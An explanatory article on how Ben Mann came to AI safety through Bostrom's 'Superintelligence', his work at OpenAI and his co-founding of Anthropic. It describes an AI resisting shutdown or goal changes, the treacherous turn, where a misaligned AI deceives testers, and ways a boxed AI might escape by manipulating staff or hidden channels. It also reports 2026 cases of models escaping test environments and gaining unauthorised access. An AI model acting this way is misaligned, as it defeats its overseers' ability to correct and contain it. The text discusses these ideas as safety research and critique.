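# Ben Mann, Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and the path to OpenAI and Anthropic

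## What does "Superintelligence" argue about the danger of AI?

Ben Mann is an AI researcher who worked on GPT-3, a system trained to predict text, at OpenAI and later co-founded another AI company, Anthropic. In about 2016, he read "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies", by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says the book made the risk from AI real to him and that he decided to join OpenAI because of it.

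Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest. He argues that building one carries an existential risk, meaning it could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

### Bostrom and his book

Bostrom grew up in Sweden and studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then physics and computational neuroscience, according to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, which few academics then studied. In 2005 he used a gift from the IT entrepreneur James Martin to set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a small group that studied humanity's largest dangers and prospects until it closed in April 2024. He had planned a book on catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until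 AI became the book's subject.

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that it came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Miles Brundage, who reviewed it for a journal in 2015, judged it by far the best work on its subject, but noted Bostrom's warning in the preface that he had probably made many mistakes. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) gave OpenAI, then a new non-profit with Musk among its founders, as one example of how seriously people took Bostrom's concern.

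Bostrom wanted to raise the alarm, but also to make the problem workable. In Andy Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, he described breaking one big problem into smaller ones that researchers could take up. Much of the vocabulary that people in AI safety still use comes from that effort.

### How a machine might pull ahead

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's reasoning premise by premise, up to the conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence. "Default" here means that Bostrom is describing what happens if nobody does anything effective to prevent the catastrophe.

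Bostrom starts from the premise that machines could come to exceed human intelligence. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he supported it by comparing brains with computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, but signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. Computers can also grow to the size of a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull. He cited a survey of leading AI experts whose median answer gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, and added that nobody really knows.

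Those figures bear much more on how far above the human level a machine could go than on how quickly it would get there. Bostrom's argument for speed relies on feedback. A machine about as capable as its designers could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He also thinks people overestimate the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which is very small on a scale that starts at zero and runs through mouse and chimpanzee. An AI that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

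Being outclassed in this way matters because intelligence gives power. The Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* repeats the book's comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans would have the advantage, which gorillas lacked, of making the first move.

### Goals and the means to them

Bostrom's alarm rests on his view that great intelligence need not bring good intentions. He set out the orthogonality thesis two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his deliberately silly examples is an AI whose final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

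Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could have a goal as pointless as counting sand. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could have all of these skills and still lack whatever would make it care about something better. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom finds some support in David Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if there are moral truths that motivate whoever fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without grasping them.

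The thesis is about what is possible, not about what is likely or how hard it would be to give a machine a good goal. But Bostrom adds that a simple goal, like calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than a humane one.

Bostrom argues that even a machine whose goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous, because of what he calls instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal, so very different agents have reason to adopt them. An agent that is switched off or given a new goal will stop working towards its present one, so it has a reason to resist both, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has reason to seek better technology, sharper thinking and more raw material.

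Modest goals offer less protection than one would expect. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. Each check would make it slightly more certain, so it would have no reason to stop unless it rated another action higher.

Bostrom qualified these claims. An agent with rivals of similar strength would have to take them into account, and he admitted that nobody fully understood how it would do so. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy if its goal survives in another. And someone could know that a machine has reason to gather resources without knowing how it would gather them.

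### An AI told to make people smile

The obvious safeguard, giving an AI a good goal, is difficult because someone has to define the goal in code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness, but no programming language has a built-in term for it. Defining happiness through other human ideas, such as enjoyment or fulfilment, isn't enough, because those ideas must also be defined, until the definition consists of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers.

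Suppose the programmers settle for a goal that a camera can check, and tell the AI to make people smile. The legal scholar John Danaher, who analyzed this case in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that the designers would probably expect the AI to tell jokes. They would be right while the AI is weak, because jokes are the best means it has.

A more capable AI has more ways to make people smile. A joke makes some of the audience smile for a few seconds, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a beaming position makes them all smile permanently, which meets the goal as written far better. The designers cared about amusement and happiness, but they left both out of the instruction because they thought them too obvious to state.

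Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who stated it. The AI may know exactly what its designers intended, but its goal refers only to smiles, not to their intentions.

Patching the instruction does not help much. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, lists a variant in which the designers forbid any tampering with facial muscles and the AI alters brain chemistry instead. If they change the goal to happiness, the AI can meet it by putting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. In his talk, Bostrom described a version with electrodes in the face and called such cases cartoon examples. He does not expect these particular disasters. The general worry is that a powerful optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest, will sacrifice anything its designers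 left out of the score.

### Why good behaviour may prove little

Bostrom argues that testing may not catch the mistake because of what he calls the treacherous turn, which he describes in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which self-driving vehicles and military robots become safer as they become smarter, so people naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. A laboratory then tests a promising general AI in a closed environment, finds it helpful and cooperative, and lets it out.

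"Superintelligence" argues that an AI's record of good behaviour can be accurate and still not show that the AI is safe. A weak AI with a bad goal has good reason to cooperate, since people would otherwise shut it down. That reason disappears once the AI is too strong for anyone to stop. A dangerous AI that understands its position would therefore behave well in tests, just as a safe one would.

An AI could also turn against people without having deliberately deceived them beforehand. The AI built to make people smile could tell jokes for years in good faith because it had thought of nothing better, then change course when it found a more effective method. If it was not yet strong enough to carry out the new plan, it would then have a reason to hide it. Bostrom even allows for an AI that lets its makers destroy it, malfunctioning in a reassuring way so that they place more trust in a successor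 with similar goals.

This is the hardest premise to test, because it fits an absence of warning signs as well as their presence. It may still be true, but a good safety record can neither confirm nor refute it, so support for it has to come from reasoning about goals or from examining the machine's internals.

### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorts the remedies into two families. One, capability control, restricts what an AI can do. Its best-known form is boxing, or confining the system so that it can affect the world only through narrow, monitored channels. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also lists incentives (rewarding the system for cooperating), stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires (alarms that shut it down at signs of danger).

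Bostrom regards boxing as a stopgap because the box has to hold against something more intelligent than the people who built it. In the talk, he notes that human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time, so a superintelligent AI probably could too. Even with the network cable unplugged, it might persuade an employee to hand over a password. It might also use its own circuits to send radio signals, or offer its makers the design for a useful device with a hidden side effect. He doesn't put much faith in an off switch either. Chimpanzees had good reason to stop humans, but humans could anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent AI could do the same.

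Sealing an AI off completely would also defeat the purpose of building it, because no one could use it. Any answer that people read and act on gives the AI a way to affect the outside world.

Motivation selection, the other family of methods, aims to make an AI that would be safe even after it escaped. Programmers could write the values in directly, but this runs into the same problem as with happiness. They could give the system narrow, unambitious goals, or start with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a computer copy of a human brain, and then make it smarter. Or they could specify a procedure for finding out what people value and have the machine carry it out. Bostrom calls this last approach indirect normativity, and the reading group's notes *Superintelligence 14* explain it.

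Getting human values into an AI as its own goals is what he calls value loading, and his preferred way of doing it is to have the AI learn them. Petersen describes the formal model. The AI does not start with one fixed scoring rule. It considers many candidate rules and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

value of an act = Σ over outcomes w of P(w given the act) × Σ over rules U of P(U is right, given w) × U(w)

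Some invented numbers show how this would help with the smiles. Say the AI is 90 per cent confident that people want happiness and 10 per cent confident that they want smiles for their own sake. Paralysis scores −100 under the happiness rule and +10 under the smile rule, so its expected value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. A joke that scores +5 and +1 has an expected value of 4.6, so the AI tells the joke.

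The AI would have to estimate the probability that each rule is the right one, but nobody knew how to specify what should count as evidence. Bostrom also acknowledged that the calculation is far too large to carry out.

Petersen is more hopeful than Bostrom. He argues that a machine that has to learn its final goals must reason about them, and that this reasoning might lead it to ethics. He grants that consistent reasoning may not be enough, since one can imagine a thoroughly consistent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. His argument therefore also relies on certain further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold. He concludes only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows.

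### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's own institute, was one of the most careful critics. He gave a long interview to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020 as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. His main complaint was that very little had been written about how an AI accident could end in catastrophe, and that hardly any sceptical experts had gone through the reasoning point by point, even though donors had committed millions of dollars and many people had changed careers. The exceptions he noted to the lack of writing were Bostrom's book and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

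He also doubted the arguments because they relied on loose notions such as "general intelligence" and on toy examples. They tend to assume that a single system gets far ahead suddenly, but progress might instead be gradual, with many capable systems in use before any of them could do everything a person can. People would then probably see small failures, including minor cases of machines deceiving their designers, before any large one.

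Garfinkel also questions the step from what is possible to what is likely. He observed that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody concludes that aeroplanes will fly with open windows, because engineers do not pick designs at random. He also asked why human preferences should be different from other things machine learning can already handle without anyone writing them down exactly, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter. Language models, which learn from human writing, have since made that question more pressing.

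The best reply to the last point is Bostrom's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it, which he drew in his conversation with Fitch and not in response to Garfinkel. Psychopaths often read other people very well and use that knowledge to manipulate them. An advanced AI would certainly understand human preferences, but whether it acted on them would depend on how its makers had shaped its motives.

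That reply meets only part of the objection. A helicopter autopilot has learned to act as well as to recognise things, so training evidently shapes behaviour too. Bostrom can answer that the possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to distrust behaviour in training. If AI develops gradually, as in Garfinkel's scenario, clumsy attempts at deception ought to show up before skilled ones, which affects how much distrust is reasonable. The disagreement is over whether warnings would arrive in time and whether people would act on them, which neither man could settle by reasoning alone.

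Garfinkel still wanted AI safety to keep growing as a field, because the concerns were plausible, few people were working on them, and he saw no sure way to improve the long-term future that would be a better use of the effort. But he was uneasy about telling people to drop other good work because of arguments in this state. He had found them "quite convincing" himself when he first came across them. Mann read the book about four years before that interview appeared.

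## What does Mann say the book did to him, and do the dates fit?

Mann says that "Superintelligence" made him decide at once to join OpenAI. He was certainly working there by 2020, and his remarks suggest that he started earlier. Based on those remarks, he could have taken the job anywhere from a few months to about three years after reading the book.

Mann told the story on Lenny Rachitsky's interview show, Lenny's Podcast, on 20 July 2025. Alan D. Thompson, who writes a newsletter on AI, published a transcript as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025). Speech-recognition software transcribed the interview and another AI program formatted the text, so individual words may be wrong. For example, one colleague's surname differs from the one on the show's page, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, in Lenny's Newsletter.

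### From science fiction to Bostrom

When Rachitsky asked Mann what had first made him feel that he had to focus on safety, Mann began with the science fiction he had read growing up. He had read a lot of it, including stories in which humanity has spread across galaxies, builds vast structures around the sun to capture its energy, and has sentient robots to help. He thinks these books taught him to take a long view, and after reading them, imagining machines that could think "wasn't like a huge leap".

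Bostrom therefore had less to prove to Mann than to the many people who reject his first premise, that machines could exceed human intelligence. Mann already found that idea easy to accept, but his science fiction had given him little reason to worry about it, since the robots he describes were on humanity's side.

Mann read "Superintelligence" in "around 2016", and says the problem then became real for him. He remembers Bostrom's account of how hard it would be to align an AI system trained with the optimisation methods of the time. These methods repeatedly adjust a system's internal settings to raise its score on some measure. Mann recalls wondering whether a system trained this way would understand human values at all.

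Bostrom worries more about a machine that understands human values but doesn't care about them than about one that doesn't understand them. The two worries are connected because programmers would have to give an AI its goals while it was still too weak to grasp what "happiness" means, and by the time it could, it might also be able to stop anyone from changing those goals. Mann may also have singled out the question of understanding because he went on to explain in the interview that language models had made him more hopeful about it.

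Mann says that after reading the book, "I immediately decided I had to join OpenAI. So I did." He remembers OpenAI as a tiny research lab with "basically no claim to fame at all". He says he knew about it only because a friend knew Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer.

OpenAI was less obscure than that suggests. It launched in December 2015 with widely reported pledges of a billion dollars from Musk, Altman and other backers, although it had few results to show in its first year. Mann's memory of the friend is still plausible and probably important. "Superintelligence" gave him a reason to work on AI safety, but the original edition came out more than a year before OpenAI existed, so it could not have directed him there as the friend did.

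OpenAI was also a natural choice for someone Bostrom had just convinced, since Musk and Altman had both praised the book publicly. Mann did not mention this to Rachitsky, so it is unclear whether he knew about it at the time. He also did not explain why the danger made him want to join a laboratory trying to build general AI rather than an organisation that only studied the risks. He worked briefly at one of those organisations too.

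### Google, MIRI and "Replacing Guilt"

Mann earned a computer science degree from Columbia in 2011, according to The Org's *Benjamin Mann*, an entry on a website that collects staff profiles. The entry also lists a start-up he founded and jobs as a senior software engineer at Google and a software engineer at MIRI, the Berkeley non-profit that was among the first to study AI risk. It gives no dates for these jobs and still lists him at OpenAI, so it is a weak source even for what it includes.

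Mann says in the interview that he was part of Area 120, Google's in-house incubator, where employees could develop their own product ideas. It opened in 2016, so he must still have been at Google that year or later. If he read the book in 2016, he was probably a Google engineer at the time, or had only just left. How long he stayed afterwards is unknown.

He worked at MIRI for "a couple of months", and again he gives no year. MIRI was looking for software engineers in late 2018, when a staff member hoped to hire about ten over the following year. It ended up hiring around five. A short stint in 2018 or 2019 would fit this recruitment drive, but MIRI could have hired him earlier.

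His other link to MIRI dates from 2019, when he read "Replacing Guilt" by Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. This does not show that Mann was working there that year, because Soares had posted the essays online well before 2019 and anyone could read them.

Mann brought up Soares's book when Rachitsky asked how he copes with feeling responsible for something as large as the safety of superintelligence. He took from it the idea of resting in motion. People tend to treat rest as the normal state and work as an interruption, but Mann doubts that humans evolved that way, since hunter-gatherers would always have had food to find, children to look after or a tribe to defend. His guess about prehistory is open to question, but the practical lesson does not depend on it. If being busy is normal, people should find a pace they can keep up for years. Mann adds that it helps to be around people who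 care about the same problem.

"Replacing Guilt" was also the first title he named when Rachitsky asked which books he recommends most. The others were Richard Rumelt's "Good Strategy/Bad Strategy" and Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem", which he described as more up to date and easier to read than "Superintelligence", the book he says changed his career.

### When did he join OpenAI?

The firmest evidence comes from the GPT-3 project. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the system, lists Mann second among its authors. An OpenAI press statement about the paper described him as a software engineer working on large-scale data and infrastructure. Since he had such a large part in the work, he had presumably been at OpenAI for a while before the paper appeared in May 2020.

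Any earlier dating rests on Mann's passing remarks, four of which relate to events with known dates.

| What Mann recalls | Dated event | When he joined, if the remark describes that time |
|---|---|---|
| Musk "was there" | Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 | By February 2018 |
| Altman "wasn't really there" | Altman became chief executive in March 2019 | Before March 2019 |
| When "we started at OpenAI", nobody knew the route to general AI; GPT-2 later showed it to him | OpenAI announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, in February 2019 | Before February 2019 |
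| He gave demonstrations that helped to raise a billion dollars from Microsoft | Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment in July 2019 | Before July 2019 |

The remark about Musk implies the earliest start at OpenAI, within about two years of Mann reading the book. The remark about Altman is compatible with that but adds little, because Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator during OpenAI's first years and was only at OpenAI part-time until 2019.

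Mann may not have been describing OpenAI as it was when he joined. He goes from reading the book to joining OpenAI in a couple of short sentences, then describes what it was like "at the time". He could easily mean the OpenAI his friend told him about in 2016, when Musk was on the board.

His memory of not knowing how to reach general AI is harder to reconcile with the dates, since he places it "when we started at OpenAI". He jokes that they thought they might need a crowd of AI agents fighting on a desert island until consciousness somehow emerged. That sounds like OpenAI before 2019, when much of its best-known work involved training agents to play games. But by "we" he might mean OpenAI's staff in general, including people who arrived before him.

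GPT-2 could have impressed him whether or not he was working at OpenAI. In 2019 he and some collaborators also wrote up an experiment in training Transformer-XL, a language model, on 128 graphics processors at once. The experiment confirms that he was working seriously on language models that year, but it is weaker evidence of who employed him.

The Microsoft demonstrations are the most useful of the four because Mann says he gave them himself. If he meant the investment announced in July 2019, they place him at OpenAI by the middle of that year. But he mentioned them alongside his later work on moving GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems, so he may have combined two periods.

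If the remarks about Musk and the early days describe his arrival, Mann joined between 2016 and early 2018. "Immediately" would then be only a mild exaggeration, and he would have had time for Area 120 and a couple of months at MIRI. This version is the closest to his literal words, but no dated document shows him at OpenAI that early.

He may instead have made up his mind in 2016 and joined in the first half of 2019. His sentence allows for this, because only the decision was immediate. Leaving Google, trying MIRI and learning to train language models could easily have filled the years in between. In that case, his description of a tiny, unknown laboratory would refer to OpenAI at the time of his decision, since it was much better known by 2019.

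Another possibility is that Mann read the book later than he remembers. He said "around 2016", but he was speaking about nine years later. If he read it in 2017 or 2018, the gap is shorter and "immediately" is easier to believe, even if he started in 2019. A start date from Mann or OpenAI would rule out at least one of these versions.

The end of his time there is better documented. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic stated in a footnote to the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that Mann had been part of the company since its founding in January 2021. He therefore spent between a year and a half and a little over four years at OpenAI, depending on when he arrived.

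In the same footnote, Anthropic wrote that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder", but left him out of the group of seven founders who will together control just over half of the shareholder votes. Dina noted that a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed.

### Other tellings and other readers

No account of the story other than the one from July 2025 has turned up. Mann had appeared on the No Priors podcast a month earlier, in *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), but its chapters cover new Claude models, training methods, alignment research and safety policy, and none is about how he came to the field. He may have mentioned the book in passing. A second account, given in answer to a different question, might have included the years he skipped over with Rachitsky.

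Like Mann, other people moved into AI safety after encountering these arguments. But the career changes Garfinkel mentioned came from the arguments in general, which had circulated for years before Bostrom's book.

Soares's own career shows why that distinction matters. Like Mann, he was a software engineer at Google who went to MIRI, but he moved in 2014, before "Superintelligence" came out. He later gave much of the credit for how fast public discussion of AI risk had advanced to the book and to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The book may have had as much effect by making the subject respectable as by persuading individual readers.

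Technical training does not guarantee Mann's reaction either. In 2019, a Finnish data scientist in a local effective altruism group borrowed the book from a library, found it boring and soon gave up. AI at work meant limited statistical models that needed a lot of data, which seemed to have little to do with the powerful machines that others in the group worried about. The data scientist later went back to the book and took a course on AI safety, but in 2022 still had no settled opinion on whether the risk was serious.

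A few cases like these can't show what share of readers the book persuaded, or what share of people in AI safety came to the field through it. They are also a skewed sample, because interviewers ask for the stories of people who went on to do prominent work, like Mann, and rarely ask people who gave up on the book halfway and stayed in the same job.

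## How does Mann describe early safety work, and why did he leave OpenAI?

Mann remembers early AI safety as a tiny field with few results and no agreed method. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because he and several colleagues felt safety was not its top priority. They founded Anthropic to build advanced AI while putting safety first. By late 2026, some people in the safety movement were making much the same complaint about Anthropic.

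### A field without a method

Mann's joke about agents fighting on a desert island refers to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A system that learned this way in a simulated world might become very capable without encountering human language.

Anthropic's founders remember worrying about this too. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's recording of a conversation between its co-founders, one of them recalls the fear that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. Mann does not appear to take part, but the transcript has no speaker labels, and only some of the speakers can be identified from the stories they tell.

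One person, almost certainly Tom Brown, who is listed first on the GPT-3 paper, recalls asking his advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety. He had worked at start-ups and was "not great at math". Some told him he would have to be very good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Others doubted that powerful AI was coming. He wavered for about six months, until people at OpenAI told him he could contribute as an engineer.

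The advice about decision theory made sense at the time because MIRI, where Mann worked briefly, had concentrated on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, which left little for programmers to do. Mann was a software engineer too, so an organisation that wanted engineers for safety work would have suited him.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei and Chris Olah began at Google, tried to connect AI safety to the machine learning of the day. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its camera. Bostrom's smile example illustrates the same problem, but the robot is a machine that an engineer could imagine building.

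The speaker who seems to be Olah calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for it, and he and Amodei wanted credible authors from several institutions. He doesn't think its list of problems has held up well, but he still values it as an exercise in building consensus. A former physicist in the group says this was necessary because earlier disappointments had made AI researchers wary of ambitious claims, and people have to believe powerful AI is possible before they can take its danger seriously.

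### Does debate work now?

Mann's example of early safety work is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which made the better case. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would let people supervise systems that know far more than they do.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018 and gave a mathematical argument for it. A judge with limited time can check a proposed solution to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most researchers believe is much larger. The debaters narrow the argument down to one disputed step, and the judge only has to check that step.

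Real debaters are not perfect, and the language models of 2018 could not sustain an argument. The three researchers therefore tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a third, which had to name the digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent with random pixels to 88.9 per cent with debate.

Mann's recollection in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* that the models "weren't good enough" and the work had "basically no results" is therefore fair for debates in ordinary language, but a little too harsh for the work on digits. Weak models weren't the only obstacle. Beth Barnes and Christiano, who had studied debates between people, reported in December 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge could locate.

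In 2025, Mann said that "now that exact technique is working". The best support for this comes from a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Language models read a story, then debated which of two answers to a question about it was right. The judges had not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When the judges were weaker language models, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

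Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of questions the same year, using language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without that advantage, such as mathematics, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

So Mann is right that debate now gives results and that this required better models. But these experiments cover short questions with known answers. They don't establish that a human judge could keep a superintelligent debater honest, which is the case this safety technique was meant for.

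### GPT-3 and Altman's three tribes

GPT-3, the largest project Mann worked on at OpenAI, had 175 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), ten times as many as any comparable earlier language model. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

Mann worked on both the research and the business around it. His work moving GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems let Microsoft offer the model through Azure, its cloud service. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes one of the demonstrations OpenAI gave to win Microsoft's investment. In April 2019, a small group flew to Seattle to show an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who was the last prominent doubter. Mann gave demonstrations too, but doesn't say whether he was at this one.

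Mann says that Altman spoke of three "tribes" at OpenAI, for safety, research and the start-up, which had to keep one another in check. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Altman had used the word in a 2019 email to staff, which supports Mann's memory.

Mann thought this was the wrong approach because OpenAI's stated mission was to make the arrival of general AI safe and beneficial. He saw safety as the purpose of the whole company rather than one faction's interest. When the aims conflicted, he says, "we felt like safety wasn't the top priority". He gives no example of a decision that put another aim ahead of safety, so his claim is hard to check. He also grants that OpenAI's choices would be reasonable for someone who expected safety to be easy or a disaster to be extremely unlikely.

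Altman may simply have been describing a tension that any such company has. Anthropic's founders discuss the same competing demands in their conversation, and their solution is to make everyone responsible for the trade-offs. They are proud that product managers defend safety delays and that safety researchers worry about whether a product is practical. One founder says a company is dysfunctional when some of its staff believe others are undermining them.

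OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". It said that he had always shared its goal of responsible AI and that it supported the move. The announcement didn't mention a quarrel, but companies seldom air disputes in such announcements, so the omission is only weak evidence against Mann's account.

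Later reporting mostly agrees with him. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, several former employees told Nolan (2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part. The introduction to Hao's 2026 article for the Japanese outlet Toyo Keizai attributes Amodei's exit to a deep-rooted conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligence.

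Mann exaggerates when he says the group was "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI". Christiano, who led work there on aligning language models, left at about the same time but set up a separate research organisation.

Not all the founders were eager to start a company. One says in Anthropic's recording that he was reluctant to leave OpenAI because he did not know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world. He argued for a long time that they should set up a non-profit and do only safety research. He agreed to a company once they had acknowledged what their aims would cost.

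### Few people and a great deal of money

Mann expects AI to turn out well, but he thinks working on safety is worthwhile because so few people do it. He estimated in 2025 that fewer than a thousand people worldwide worked on safety, while the AI industry spent about $300 billion a year on data centres and other capital. Even at a generous million dollars a year per person, safety would receive at most a billion dollars, a third of one per cent of the capital spending. One more capable person makes a noticeable difference to a field that small.

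Both figures are rough, and the headcount depends on who counts as a safety researcher. A larger problem is that the argument applies equally well to a university or a non-profit. To justify a company that builds frontier models (the most capable at any given time), Mann also needs the premise that safety research requires such models. His experience with debate is some evidence for that.

Frontier models are expensive, and Mann's solution was to pay for them by selling products. OpenAI had expected the new project to concentrate on research, but he says he started Anthropic's product team from scratch and persuaded the company that it needed a product. He no longer does AI research himself. He argues that without "an economic engine", Anthropic would lack the money for future safety research and the influence that comes from having people all over the world use its models.

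Around 2024, Mann started a group called Labs to turn research into products. One result was the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. He had also run security, managed the operations team while Anthropic's president was on maternity leave, and crawled under tables to plug in cables. When people ask how to help with AI safety, he tells them they don't have to be researchers, and that Anthropic also needs finance staff and chefs.

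Mann expected safety and commercial success to conflict, but says they have often helped each other. Users liked the personality of an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, and he credits that personality to research on how an AI should behave in difficult conversations. Safety concerns have sometimes limited what Anthropic released. It built a prototype consumer app that let Claude operate a person's computer, but could not make it safe enough, so it offered the ability only to developers. That was a modest sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant losing its place at the frontier.

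### Did the safety researchers speed AI up?

Some critics in the safety movement think people with Mann's motives made the danger worse. They count him among a small group around Amodei whose work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 made ChatGPT possible and set off the race that followed.

Much of their evidence comes from Hao's book. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but hold off releasing them, to gain a lead over less careful rivals. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers still considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow more gradually.

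The lead did not last. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began opening access to the model in June. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their employers to do the same. Critics also reject the defense that someone else would have built GPT-3 anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, but its leaders held back from an all-out effort until ChatGPT alarmed them.

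In Anthropic's recording, the founders reply that the scaling was safety work. Amodei's safety team scaled up models partly to forecast AI progress, so that others would take the risks seriously. The team also wanted to train language models on human judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the models were not yet capable enough. One founder calls this "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

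That may well have been the motive, but it doesn't answer a criticism about consequences. The reasoning also has no obvious stopping point, because a stronger model will always make some new safety experiment possible. On the other side, nobody can say with confidence how much later a system like ChatGPT would have appeared without these researchers. Mann's share is even harder to isolate, since the GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. If his demonstrations helped win Microsoft's money, they may have mattered as much as his research, because the deal gave OpenAI much of its computing power.

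Amodei calls Anthropic's broader defence the "race to the top". If a leading company shows that careful development can succeed commercially, its rivals will have a reason to copy the precautions. One founder compares this to a carmaker introducing seat belts. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the company must be at the frontier for this to work. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites its support for a Californian safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

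However, rivals can copy a company's speed as easily as its safety practices. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. If he is right, a careful company in the lead faces the same pressure as its rivals and also adds to it.

### The break of 2026

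Benton left Anthropic in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, rather than start another laboratory as Mann had. His complaint resembles Mann's about OpenAI, except that Benton blamed the whole industry.

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That summer, both had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher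 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

A month later Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of modern machine learning, published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies. He told those who put safety first to leave. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

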